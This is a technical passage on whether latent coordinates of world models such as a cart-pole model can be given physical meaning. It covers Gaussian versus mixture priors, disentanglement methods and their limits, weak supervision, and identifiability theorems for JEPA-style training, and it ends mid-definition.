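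The inspector could fit a latent to the cart-pole model's activations twice, first with a Gaussian prior and then with a mixture prior that has several peaks. Both fits should preserve the forecast about equally well, since a pattern could otherwise disappear only because one latent holds less information. Each fit should be repeated from several random starts to separate the effect of the prior from ordinary variation between runs. The inspector should then compare gaps, loops and the number of dimensions, because individual coordinates can differ between two equally good fits.

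The two priors should also have opposite biases. A Gaussian prior closes gaps and a mixture prior opens them, so a gap that remains under the Gaussian is good evidence of separate clusters, while one that appears only under the mixture is not. In 192 dimensions, a Gaussian and a uniform distribution on a sphere would be a poor pair because they are so similar that agreement between them is weak evidence.

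The test will reject some real structure. If a two-dimensional Gaussian prior has filled in the ring of the pole's angles, the ring will appear only under the other prior, and the inspector will wrongly discard it. The inspector should therefore check a pattern that fails more directly, for example by following the latent through one full turn of the pole to see whether it returns to where it started.

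Refitting works best for fitted latents, because the world model stays the same. To change the prior on a built-in latent, the inspector has to retrain the world model, which produces a second model with its own encoder and errors. A pattern that both models share is better evidence about the environment and the recordings than about the model under inspection.

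## Whether a single coordinate stands for a single quantity

An inspector can safely label a latent coordinate "cart position" only if it follows the cart's position and nothing else, and if no other coordinate holds part of that position. A coordinate that rises whenever the cart moves right may still fail these conditions. There is reason to doubt that they hold, because the variables that Chen and colleagues extracted changed from one restart to the next.

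### Holding a quantity and isolating it

Disentanglement is the property that each latent coordinate follows one factor of the world. It is a stronger property than decodability, which means only that a probe can recover the factor from the latent as a whole. Take the earlier latent that mixes the cart's position $p$ and the pole's angle $\theta$. If both are rescaled to independent standard Gaussians, and their sum and difference are rescaled to match, it stores

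$$u = \frac{p+\theta}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{p-\theta}{\sqrt2}.$$

A linear probe recovers $p$ and $\theta$ exactly from $u$ and $v$ together. But each coordinate alone accounts for only half the variance of $p$ and half the variance of $\theta$, and moving the cart changes both coordinates.

A Gaussian prior can't prefer the unmixed version. The joint density of $p$ and $\theta$ is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(p^2+\theta^2)/2},$$

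and since $u^2 + v^2 = p^2 + \theta^2$, the pair $(u,v)$ has exactly the same density. The change from one pair to the other is a rotation by 45 degrees (with a reflection), and a standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, in any number of dimensions. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give an example with faces. If three coordinates hold the direction of the face, the skin's brightness and the length of the hair, one rotation turns the first into 0.75 of the direction plus 0.25 of the brightness plus 0.61 of the hair length. A decoder can reconstruct the face just as well, but no coordinate has a name any more.

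One common score for disentanglement is the mutual information gap, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). For each true factor, it takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about that factor and divides the difference between those two amounts of information by the factor's entropy. The mixed pair above scores zero. An angle stored as a sine and a cosine also scores zero if all angles are equally common, because the two coordinates are equally informative about it. An inspector can still easily read the angle from that pair, so a low score for an angle doesn't necessarily mean that its coordinates are hard to interpret.

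### The hope behind β-VAE

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) hoped to discover the separate factors from raw images alone. Their method raises the weight $\beta$ on the KL term, which penalises departure from the prior. Because the prior's coordinates are independent, a heavier penalty might make the latent's coordinates independent too, and these might correspond to the separate causes of the image. They proposed choosing $\beta$ with weakly labelled data or by looking at the results, so a person still had to recognise a good outcome.

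*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes the effect to the narrow bottleneck that a high $\beta$ creates. It also proposes starting with a small information capacity and raising it during training, so the encoder can learn factors one at a time, beginning with the one that reduces the reconstruction error most. In the earlier flickering-lamp example, the order would be the lamp, the cart and then the pole. But according to the paper, nobody knew why the coordinates should line up with factors a person would recognise.

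Later methods aimed at independence more directly. Hoffman and Johnson had split the average KL term into information and a mismatch between the cloud of latents, $q(z)$, and the prior. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement* splits the mismatch again:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

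The first part is the total correlation, which is zero only when the coordinates are independent. The second compares each coordinate separately with its prior. The paper's method, β-TCVAE, increases the weight on the total correlation and leaves the rest of the ELBO unchanged, so it can encourage independence without also reducing the information in the coordinates. According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), this choice gave the method's best results.

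Independence is a poor proxy for disentanglement, however. If $p$ and $\theta$ are independent Gaussians, the total correlation is zero for both $(p,\theta)$ and $(u,v)$, so the penalty is the same for both pairs. If $p$ and $\theta$ are correlated, the penalty can be lower for the wrong pair. Two Gaussian coordinates with correlation $\rho$ have a total correlation of $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. If a controller keeps the cart's position and the pole's angle correlated at 0.9, their total correlation is 0.83 nats, while that of $u$ and $v$ is zero, so the penalty pushes a VAE trained on those recordings to mix position and angle.

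### Why images alone can't settle it

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem isn't special to Gaussians. Let $z$ have at least two coordinates and a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, yet

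$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \ne 0 \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

In words, changing any one coordinate of $z$ changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

It is easy to mix two independent factors without changing their joint distribution. Suppose both are uniform between 0 and 1, a distribution that isn't symmetric under rotation. We can convert each to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) as Gaussians, then (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and finally (0.82, 0.82). The new factors are again uniform and independent, but each depends on both of the old ones.

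Two worlds can produce the same images in the same proportions from different underlying factors. In the first, a camera turns $z$ into an image. In the second, the factors are $f(z)$, and a different camera undoes $f$ and then makes the same image. A method that trains only on images will learn the same latents in both worlds, and those latents can be disentangled for at most one of them.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every world, so neither independence nor a good ELBO is enough to show that a set of axes is labeled correctly. A method may still succeed in practice if its built-in preference (its inductive bias) happens to suit the world it is used on.

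### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well the existing preferences worked. They trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image datasets with known factors. For each method and dataset, they used six regularisation strengths and 50 random starts at each strength, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network design and ten latent coordinates. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

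On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent. The random start accounted for the remaining 41 percent. A run with a bad setting and a lucky start often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky start.

Choosing a good setting in advance hardly helped either. Locatello and colleagues picked the setting that scored best in one test and checked how often a model trained with it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model from a different random start:

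| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance is about 50 percent, and even the 80.7 percent required labels, because all six measures need the true factors. Someone inspecting an unlabelled latent would need a measure that works without them. Locatello and colleagues tried several, including the reconstruction error, the ELBO and the total correlation, and found none that reliably picked out the good models.

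People usually plot the means of a VAE's latents, but the total-correlation penalty applies to the latents after the encoder adds noise. In their experiments, stronger regularisation generally came with lower total correlation in the noisy latents but higher total correlation in the means. Noise can hide a strong dependence between the means. For example, suppose the means of two coordinates each have variance 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9. If the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.8 to each, the noisy coordinates have a correlation of only 0.18 and look nearly independent. One method, DIP-VAE-I, avoided this problem because its loss decorrelates the means.

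The study is limited by its simple images and its use of single frames with no motion, and a wider range of settings might have favoured some methods. It found no reliable sign that disentangled latents let a classifier learn from fewer examples, but it didn't test whether people find them easier to interpret, which is why an inspector would want them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version, adds that the measures of disentanglement differ systematically from one another.

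Researchers have kept refining the regulariser. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses one term to control how much information enters the latent and another to control how the coordinates divide it. A better regulariser may well suit more datasets, but the theorem still applies if the model is trained on unlabelled single images.

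### Why the axes often look tidy anyway

β-VAEs do often produce coordinates that a person can name, far more often than random rotations would. Rolínek and colleagues traced this to a shortcut in the encoder. The usual encoder gives each coordinate its own standard deviation, so its noise is independent across coordinates. Designers chose this form, presumably, because it is cheap to compute. If the encoder could output any Gaussian, including one with correlated noise, rotating the latent and adjusting the decoder to match would leave the ELBO unchanged. With independent noise it does not.

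The lamp and the cart show why. Their variances in the image were 9 and 1, and the decoder noise was 0.1. At $\beta = 1$ the encoder's noise has variance 0.011 in the lamp coordinate and 0.1 in the cart coordinate. Drawn on a plot, the encoder's uncertainty about one image is an upright ellipse, narrow along the lamp axis. Rotate the latent by 45 degrees and the true posterior becomes a tilted ellipse, but the encoder can still output only upright ones. The ELBO falls short of $\log p(x)$ by the KL divergence between the two, which for principal variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ is

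$$\ln\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{2\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}.$$

For the lamp and the cart, the loss is $\ln(10/6)$, or 0.51 nats per image. Training removes it by rotating the axes until each aligns with a principal direction, as in PCA.

Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version for nonlinear decoders. Near each image, minimising the error caused by the encoder's noise favours a decoder in which different coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions. The proof simplifies the loss by assuming that some coordinates carry precise information and the rest are pure noise. In their experiments, the simplified KL term stayed within 3 percent of the real one for at least 90 percent of training. They also had to optimise the logarithm of the noise error instead of the error itself, and they call the argument "mildly indirect".

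Their control experiment is more convincing than the proof. They compared a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise with an ordinary β-VAE and a plain autoencoder. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the best single coordinate predicts a factor than the second best does. The dSprites dataset contains images of simple shapes, and the synthetic datasets embed a flat rectangle or square in a space of three or six dimensions.

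| Dataset | β-VAE, independent noise | β-VAE, correlated noise | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Allowing correlated noise eliminated the β-VAE's advantage on all three datasets. The word "tidy" can also mislead, since the 0.33 in the first row is far from one coordinate per factor.

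#### When two directions vary equally

If $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, the formula gives zero. The uncertainty is then circular and has no tilt, so nothing fixes the orientation of the axes. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on the linear synthetic data by varying the range of one factor relative to the other. When the ranges were equal, four restarts gave four different rotations.

| Ratio of ranges | Penalty for a 45-degree rotation (formula) | Disentanglement score |
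|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 nats | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 nats | 0.76 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.080 nats | 0.98 ± 0.06 |

In a linear model with plenty of training, a small difference in variance is enough to determine the axes. If an object moved equally far in two directions across a table, the axes for its position would still be arbitrary.

#### When a principal direction is not a quantity

Stable axes can also be the wrong ones, because a principal direction is a pattern of pixels and two physical quantities may change the same pixels. Moving the cart moves the pole along with it, while leaning the pole moves only the pole. Take a toy image with one number for the cart's pixels, equal to $p$, and one for the pole's pixels, equal to $p + \theta$, where $p$ and $\theta$ are independent with variance 1. The principal variances are 2.62 and 0.38, far enough apart to fix the axes firmly. But the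 first coordinate comes out as

$$z_1 = 0.85\,p + 0.53\,\theta,$$

and the second as $0.53\,p - 0.85\,\theta$. Every restart would give the same two coordinates, up to sign and order, and neither is the cart's position. Agreement between restarts is therefore weak evidence for a label.

LeWM lacks even this mechanism, since its encoder adds no noise. Rotating all its latents and adjusting its predictor to match changes neither the squared prediction error nor an ideal SIGReg score. An inspector should therefore expect no meaning in individual coordinates and look for meaningful directions in the latent space instead.

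### What can fix the meaning of an axis

The theorem assumes that the method has only a set of separate images. Extra information can distinguish between representations that fit those images equally well, and a recording of a world model usually includes such information.

A label for the circumstances of each recording can help identify which coordinates stand for single quantities. Suppose the cart's position has variance 1 in one set of recordings and 4 in another, while the pole's angle has variance 1 in both. The mixed coordinates $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated in the first set but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second, so only the unmixed pair is independent in both. If both variances had grown by the same factor, $u$ and $v$ would have stayed uncorrelated, and the second set would not have helped distinguish the two pairs. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved a general result of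 this type in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020). It applies to VAEs whose prior depends on an observed auxiliary variable, such as a class label or a time index. If that variable changes the prior in enough different ways, and some further conditions hold, the latent is fixed up to the order of the coordinates and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

Change over time can also show whether coordinates are mixed. Suppose the cart's position correlates at 0.98 from one frame to the next, while the lamp flickers at random. If a latent mixes the two as $u$ and $v$ do, the value of $u$ in one frame correlates at 0.49 with the value of $v$ in the next. Unmixed coordinates have no such correlation. Locatello and colleagues name temporal structure, interaction and weak supervision as promising ways around their theorem. But the correlation argument requires sources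 that evolve independently. A cart-pole's state variables don't, because the cart's current velocity determines its position a moment later, and the pole's lean affects how the cart moves. Methods that assume independent sources are therefore more reliable for separating the lamp from the cart-pole than for separating the cart-pole's own variables.

A designer can also create the information. Peper and colleagues shifted the cart in a training image by a known distance, rotated the pole by a known angle, and required the corresponding coordinates to change by the same amounts:

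$$\|\mathrm{enc}(T(x)) - g(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|^2,$$

where $T$ alters the image and $g$ is the matching change in the latent. In their tests this reduced the error in predicted physical states at every horizon. It works only for changes that someone can make in an image, which includes moving a cart but not changing its mass.

#### Weak labels

The most direct remedy is to tell the encoder what a coordinate should mean. Exact labels are rare outside simulators, but many machines have rough ones, for instance from GPS. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, trained world models for the cart-pole, a lunar lander and a small racing car on labels of this kind. For each quantity in each frame they took an interval around the true value, shifted it at random, and drew 50 samples from it. The width of the interval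 was 0, 5 or 10 percent of the quantity's range. On a two-metre rail, the widest setting moves the centre of the interval by up to 10 centimetres either way. The loss pulls the physical part of the latent, $z^*$, towards the average of the samples:

$$L_{\text{interp}} = \Big\|z^* - \frac{1}{50}\sum_{l=1}^{50} \xi^{(l)}\Big\|^2.$$

Mao and colleagues supply the equations of motion and learn the constants in training. Their model computes velocities from two successive estimates of the state, then uses the equations to predict later states.

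The study compared two designs. In the one-stage design, a single encoder produces labeled coordinates and others that hold whatever else the decoder needs. In the two-stage design, a vision autoencoder is trained first and then frozen, and a second network reads the physical quantities from the autoencoder's latent. The second network is in effect a probe, except that the forecast runs on its output. The forecast therefore depends on the position coordinate, because the equations use it. Each design had a continuous version and a discrete one, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned list of 512 vectors.

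Mao and colleagues report that their models predicted physical states over 30 steps more accurately than the alternatives they tried, and that the two-stage discrete version was the best overall. They give these errors only as plots. Part of the advantage must come from the equations, which the purely data-driven alternatives didn't have. The figures they print for the cart-pole measure something else, namely how often a fixed controller chooses the right action when it sees the model's reconstructed image:

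| Design | Exact labels | 5% interval | 10% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage, continuous | 98.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| One-stage, discrete | 95.0% | 91.5% | 87.2% |
| Two-stage, continuous | 95.5% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Two-stage, discrete | 97.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

The one-stage continuous model performs best on this test at every noise level. But the test measures how much useful detail remains in the image, which is at best indirect evidence about what any coordinate means.

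The labels were also easier to learn from than the word "weak" suggests. The loss uses only the average of the 50 samples, which is itself a noisy label, although Mao and colleagues call their supervision strictly weaker than ordinary noisy labels because the model sees only samples from an unknown distribution. The errors in these averages have zero mean, so they should largely cancel over thousands of frames. If a real sensor always placed the cart five centimetres too far right, the encoder would learn the same error, but the study doesn't test that case.

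The claim that the model recovers the true physical constants needs a similar caution. For the cart-pole, the learnable constants include the pole's length, the masses of the pole and the cart, and the size of the push. In the equations that Mao and colleagues list, doubling both masses and the push leaves every trajectory unchanged, so no amount of video or position labels can determine all four constants. The motion determines only the length and the ratios among the masses and the push. If the absolute masses also came out right, their scale must have come from somewhere else, such as the starting values. As with rotation, different sets of values fit the data equally well, and choosing between them requires outside information.

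Labels may also cover only some of the coordinates. Peper and colleagues (2025) used a latent of 64 coordinates and labelled only the first few. When they had labels for the cart-pole's positions and angles but not its velocities, they estimated the velocities from successive positions and used the estimates as labels too, which improved the predictions at every horizon. The other 60 or so coordinates had no labels, so they could hold a second copy of the cart's position, and the decoder might draw the cart from that copy. An inspector can check by changing only the labelled coordinate and decoding the result. If the cart stays where it was, the label is accurate as a measurement, but the decoder is using other coordinates to place the cart.

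## When a learned latent provably recovers the state of the world

Linear identifiability is a guarantee that a learned latent equals the true variables of the world up to an invertible linear map. A linear probe could then recover every variable exactly. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled single images can't provide this guarantee, but world models train on successive frames. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that pairs of successive frames are enough in one idealised class of worlds.

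### The theorem

Let $z$ hold the $N$ true variables at one moment and $z'$ the same variables at the next. Let $h(z)$ be the latent that the encoder produces from the image of $z$. Training minimises the average squared change in the latent,

$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2,$$

while keeping the latents a standard Gaussian. This is the objective of *LeJEPA*, with SIGReg treated as an exact constraint. Unlike LeWM's loss, it involves no actions and no predictor. The theorem makes these assumptions:

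- The true variables are independent standard Gaussians.
- Each variable changes by itself according to $z_i' = \rho z_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is the same number between 0 and 1 for every variable. This rule leaves the distribution of the variables unchanged from step to step.
- The images preserve all the information in $z$, and the encoder is flexible enough to extract it.
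- The latent has exactly $N$ coordinates.
- Training has unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible loss.

Under these assumptions, $L(h)$ is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and it reaches that value only if

$$h(z) = Qz,$$

where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The latent then also follows the same transition rule as the true variables. The rotation remains unknown because neither the Gaussian constraint nor the loss changes when the latent rotates.

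Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They entered some standard results as axioms, including the properties of Hermite polynomials, so Lean verified the steps connecting those results but not the results themselves.

### Why a nonlinear coordinate has a higher loss

If a coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, its average squared change is $2 - 2c$, where $c$ is its correlation from one frame to the next. The proof therefore has to show that no nonlinear coordinate has a higher correlation than a linear one.

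Hermite polynomials split a coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. For a single variable, the first three are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$, and they are uncorrelated when $z$ is a standard Gaussian. With several variables, products such as $z_1z_2$ also count as quadratic. The transition shrinks each part by a different factor. The expected value of the quadratic part at the next step is

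$$\mathbb{E}[z'^2 - 1 \mid z] = \rho^2 z^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2(z^2-1),$$

so it shrinks by $\rho^2$, while the linear part shrinks only by $\rho$. A part of degree $d$ shrinks by $\rho^d$, and parts of different degrees stay uncorrelated across frames. If $w_d$ is the share of a coordinate's variance at degree $d$, then

$$c = w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho.$$

Equality holds only when all the variance is linear. If every coordinate is linear with variance 1 and no two are correlated, the only possible maps are rotations and reflections.

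Suppose $\rho = 0.9$ and a coordinate has 80 percent of its variance in the linear part and 20 percent in the quadratic part. Its correlation is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.882$, so its loss is 0.236, compared with 0.2 for a linear coordinate. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by removing the quadratic part.

An inspector couldn't detect the quadratic part from the loss alone, because the true $\rho$ is unknown and a linear coordinate in a world with $\rho = 0.882$ would have the same loss. Comparing frames two steps apart would barely help, since the correlations would be 0.779 for the nonlinear coordinate and 0.778 for the linear one.

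### Why the world has to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose the variables are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each one changes by a function of its own value plus independent noise. If every latent that minimises the loss is linear in the variables, the variables must be Gaussian.

This would be almost trivial if the latents had to be exactly Gaussian, because an invertible linear map can't turn a non-Gaussian vector into a Gaussian one. The converse is stronger because it requires only that the latent's coordinates be uncorrelated with variance 1. The best coordinate is then the function of the variable that changes most slowly. The proof works in continuous time, where the slowest function $\varphi$ of a variable with density $p$ and noise strength $K$ satisfies

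$$\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{d}{dz}\big[K\,p\,\varphi'\big] = -\lambda\varphi,$$

and $\lambda$ measures how fast it changes. If $\varphi(z) = z$, the equation reduces to $K(\log p)' = -\lambda z$. Integrating gives $\log p = -\lambda z^2/2K$ plus a constant, which is a Gaussian.

For other distributions, the slowest function still always rises or always falls as the variable increases, so it preserves the order of the variable's values. The distortion can be mild. Suppose the cart drifts at random along its rail, turns back at the ends and visits every position $p$ between 0 and 1 equally often. The slowest function is then $\cos(\pi p)$, and a linear probe can predict position from it almost perfectly, as in the earlier example. If a single coordinate had to be exactly Gaussian and preserve the order of positions, a linear probe would explain about 95 percent of the variance in position.

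Gaussian variables aren't sufficient, because the transition must also be linear. Klindt and colleagues give a counterexample in which the sign of $z$ flips at each step whenever $z$ lies between −1 and 1, before the usual shrinking and noise. The variable stays Gaussian, but with $\rho = 0.9$, its correlation with its next value drops to 0.54, while the quadratic part, which the flip doesn't affect, still has a correlation of 0.81. If the latent's covariance is the only constraint, the quadratic coordinate has a lower loss than a linear one, so the best latent is no longer linear. No continuous process with constant noise behaves this way over short intervals, so the counterexample matters more for systems with sudden jumps.

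#### When variables change at different speeds

The assumption that every variable has the same $\rho$ matters more for physical systems. Suppose the cart's position has a correlation of 0.98 between frames and the pole's velocity has a correlation of 0.95. The quadratic part of the position then has a correlation of $0.98^2 = 0.960$, which is higher than the velocity's. A two-coordinate latent would therefore have a lower loss by storing the position and its square than by storing the position and the velocity.

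In general, the fastest variable must change less than twice as fast as the slowest. Klindt and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment where the encoder replaced a fast variable with the quadratic part of a slow one. A longer latent might hold both, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### How much error an imperfect loss allows

Training never reaches the exact minimum. Let $\delta$ be the excess loss over a linear latent with the same total variance, and let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the latent's covariance matrix and the identity. Klindt and colleagues proved that, for some rotation $Q$,

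$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z) - Qz\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

$D$ is an upper limit on the variance of the latent's nonlinear part. In the example with $\rho = 0.9$, the excess loss is 0.036, so $D = 0.036/0.18 = 0.2$, which equals the 20 percent of the variance that is in the quadratic part. The bound on the total error is 0.24, and the actual error is 0.21.

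The bound becomes less useful when successive frames are nearly identical. At $\rho = 0.99$, the same nonlinear coordinate has an excess loss of only 0.004, and an excess of 0.036 would not rule out a completely nonlinear latent. Pairing frames that are farther apart makes nonlinearity easier to detect.

A rotation doesn't change distances, so a planner that scores states by their distance to a goal, as LeWM's does, chooses the same actions in the rotated latent as it would with the true variables. Klindt and colleagues prove this for any planning objective that is unchanged by rotation. They assume the planner already has the correct dynamics in the latent space, and none of their theorems shows that a model learns how actions affect the state.

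### Experiments on the theorem

Klindt and colleagues first scrambled two Gaussian variables in four ways. One of these rotated each point about the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, which produces a spiral but leaves the distribution exactly Gaussian. An encoder that copied these scrambled inputs would satisfy SIGReg perfectly, so only the alignment of successive observations can undo the spiral. The trained encoders recovered the original variables up to rotation in all four cases.

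When SIGReg's weight in the two-term loss was 0.5, the latents were Gaussian but contained almost no information about the variables. A linear probe predicted the variables with an $R^2$ above 0.97 when the weight was between 0.001 and 0.005 and $\rho$ was 0.9 or 0.95.

They then increased the number of variables from 2 to 4,096. The $R^2$ stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables, it fell to 0.663 at a batch size of 256 but recovered to 0.999 at a batch size of 1,024. A linear probe on the scrambled observations scored between 0.73 and 0.78, so the encoders had undone a real nonlinearity. However, the encoders had an advantage because their architecture was the exact inverse of the one that scrambled the observations.

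In another experiment with eight true variables, a latent with fewer than eight coordinates kept some of the variables almost intact and lost most of the others. Longer latents recovered no more than one with eight. The experiment also suggests a way to count the variables, through the participation ratio

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the latent's principal components. The ratio equalled the latent's length up to eight and fell below it after that.

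#### From random poses to a robot's movements

The most informative experiment for world models used images of Reacher, a two-jointed arm. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders with two latent coordinates, then measured how well a linear map from the true joint angles predicted the latent. When the angles followed the theorem's Gaussian process, the $R^2$ rose from 0.67 at $\rho = 0.3$ to 0.95 at $\rho = 0.99$. When they trained instead on pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm, the map predicted at most half the variance of the latent.

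Inspecting the model raises the reverse question of how well a linear probe on the latent recovers the angles. The table gives the $R^2$ for each joint at several separations between the paired frames. The second column is the square of the slower joint's correlation between paired frames, which is the correlation its quadratic part would have if the angle were Gaussian.

| Frames apart | Slower joint's correlation, squared | Faster joint's correlation | $R^2$, slower joint | $R^2$, faster joint |
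|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

When the frames were two apart, the quadratic part of the slower joint would have been more predictable than the faster joint, and the latent kept almost no information about the faster joint. Recovery was much better when the frames were 16 apart, where the two correlations were about equal. This pattern fits the rule about speeds but doesn't prove it, because the angles also wrapped around at their limits and were not Gaussian.

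Despite these low scores, Ivashkov and colleagues recovered the same joint angles almost perfectly from a SIGReg latent with 192 coordinates. A wide latent can store many nonlinear functions of an angle, and a linear probe can combine them to recover the angle, even though the latent as a whole is not a linear map of the state.

Klindt and colleagues also added a predictor to the loss, as LeWM does. With eight variables, the $R^2$ was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. They point out that the theorem doesn't cover the neural network, which could compensate for a nonlinear latent.

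### Spheres and tori

The converse theorem applies to variables on a straight line, so it doesn't cover directions or angles. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to states on curved surfaces. Its positive pairs come from a random process that stays on the surface and leaves the distribution of states unchanged. The regulariser pushes the latents towards that same distribution, so the designer has to know the surface in advance.

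Suppose the pole's angle $\theta$ is uniform on a circle and drifts at random. Its cosine and sine each have correlation $\rho$ between frames. The next slowest functions, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, have correlation $\rho^4$. At $\rho = 0.9$ that is 0.656, compared with 0.81 for a quadratic part in a Gaussian world. Nonlinear latents therefore have a higher loss on the circle than in the Gaussian world, and a given excess loss allows only 37 percent as much nonlinear variance. This advantage shrinks on higher-dimensional spheres and vanishes as the dimension goes to infinity.

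For a surface in general, Nicollier and colleagues state three conditions:

1. The probability of a state depends only on its distance from the origin, in proportion to $e^{-\lambda\|z\|^2/2}$. If all states are equally far from the origin, this means a uniform distribution.
2. The surface curves in such a way that every coordinate loses its correlation at the same rate, $\lambda$. Formally, $\Delta z = -\lambda z^{\perp}$, where $\Delta$ is the surface's version of the second derivative and $z^{\perp}$ is the part of $z$ at right angles to the surface.
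3. Every other function that isn't constant or a linear combination of the coordinates changes faster.

If the coordinates also have mean 0, equal variances and no correlation with one another, then every latent with the lowest loss is the true state after a rotation or reflection that maps the surface onto itself. Spheres satisfy the conditions, and so do tori built from circles of equal radius. Tori built from circles of different radii do not, because the circles' coordinates change at different rates.

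#### What a mismatched target does

Nicollier and colleagues tested three kinds of rendered images, each with two degrees of freedom: a robot at a Gaussian-distributed position on a plane, an object viewed from a random direction on a sphere, and an arm with two uniformly distributed joint angles, which form a torus. The table gives the $R^2$ of a linear probe for the true state under each target distribution, with the number of coordinates in brackets.

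| True state | Gaussian target (2) | Sphere target (3) | Torus target (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (2) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Sphere (3) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Torus (4) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target gave the best score in every row. But the torus result averages only the five successful runs out of ten, and the other five averaged 0.597. The alignment loss was also higher in those five, which suggests that training stopped at a poor solution, perhaps one that recorded only one of the two angles. Someone without labels could use that loss to identify the failed runs.

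Some of the low scores occur because the latent has too few coordinates, not because of the target's shape. A linear probe on two numbers can recover at most two independent directions. The torus state has four directions of equal variance, so the highest possible score with the Gaussian target is 0.5, and the latent reached 0.493. The limit for the sphere state is 0.667, and the measured score matches it within the margin of error. The limit for the torus state with the sphere target is 0.75. The cases where the latent had enough coordinates and still did worse, with scores of 0.909, 0.606 and 0.921, are clearer evidence of distortion.

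A second experiment removes this problem. The true state was a pair of points on two spheres, with up to 128 degrees of freedom between them. At 128 degrees of freedom, the matched target scored 0.967, while a Gaussian target with the same number of coordinates scored 0.795 with SIGReg and 0.846 with another regulariser. The shape of the target therefore affected recovery even when the latent was long enough. Nicollier and colleagues used the true states to choose the strength of each regulariser, which someone inspecting an unlabelled model couldn't do.

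### Removing the last rotation

Even when recovery is perfect, both theorems leave the rotation undetermined, so a single coordinate may mix the cart's position with the pole's angle. The distribution of the latents can't determine the right axes, so *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the images to look for the rotation in which each part of the observation depends on as few coordinates as possible. Klindt and Balestriero co-wrote the paper, so it builds on the first theorem more than it provides an independent test.

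The dependency footprint of a variable is the set of observed values, such as pixels, that it affects. Formally, if $D_{ri}(z) = \partial x_r/\partial z_i$ is the effect of variable $i$ on pixel $r$, the footprint is

$$S_i = \{\,r : D_{ri}(z) \neq 0 \text{ with positive probability}\,\}.$$

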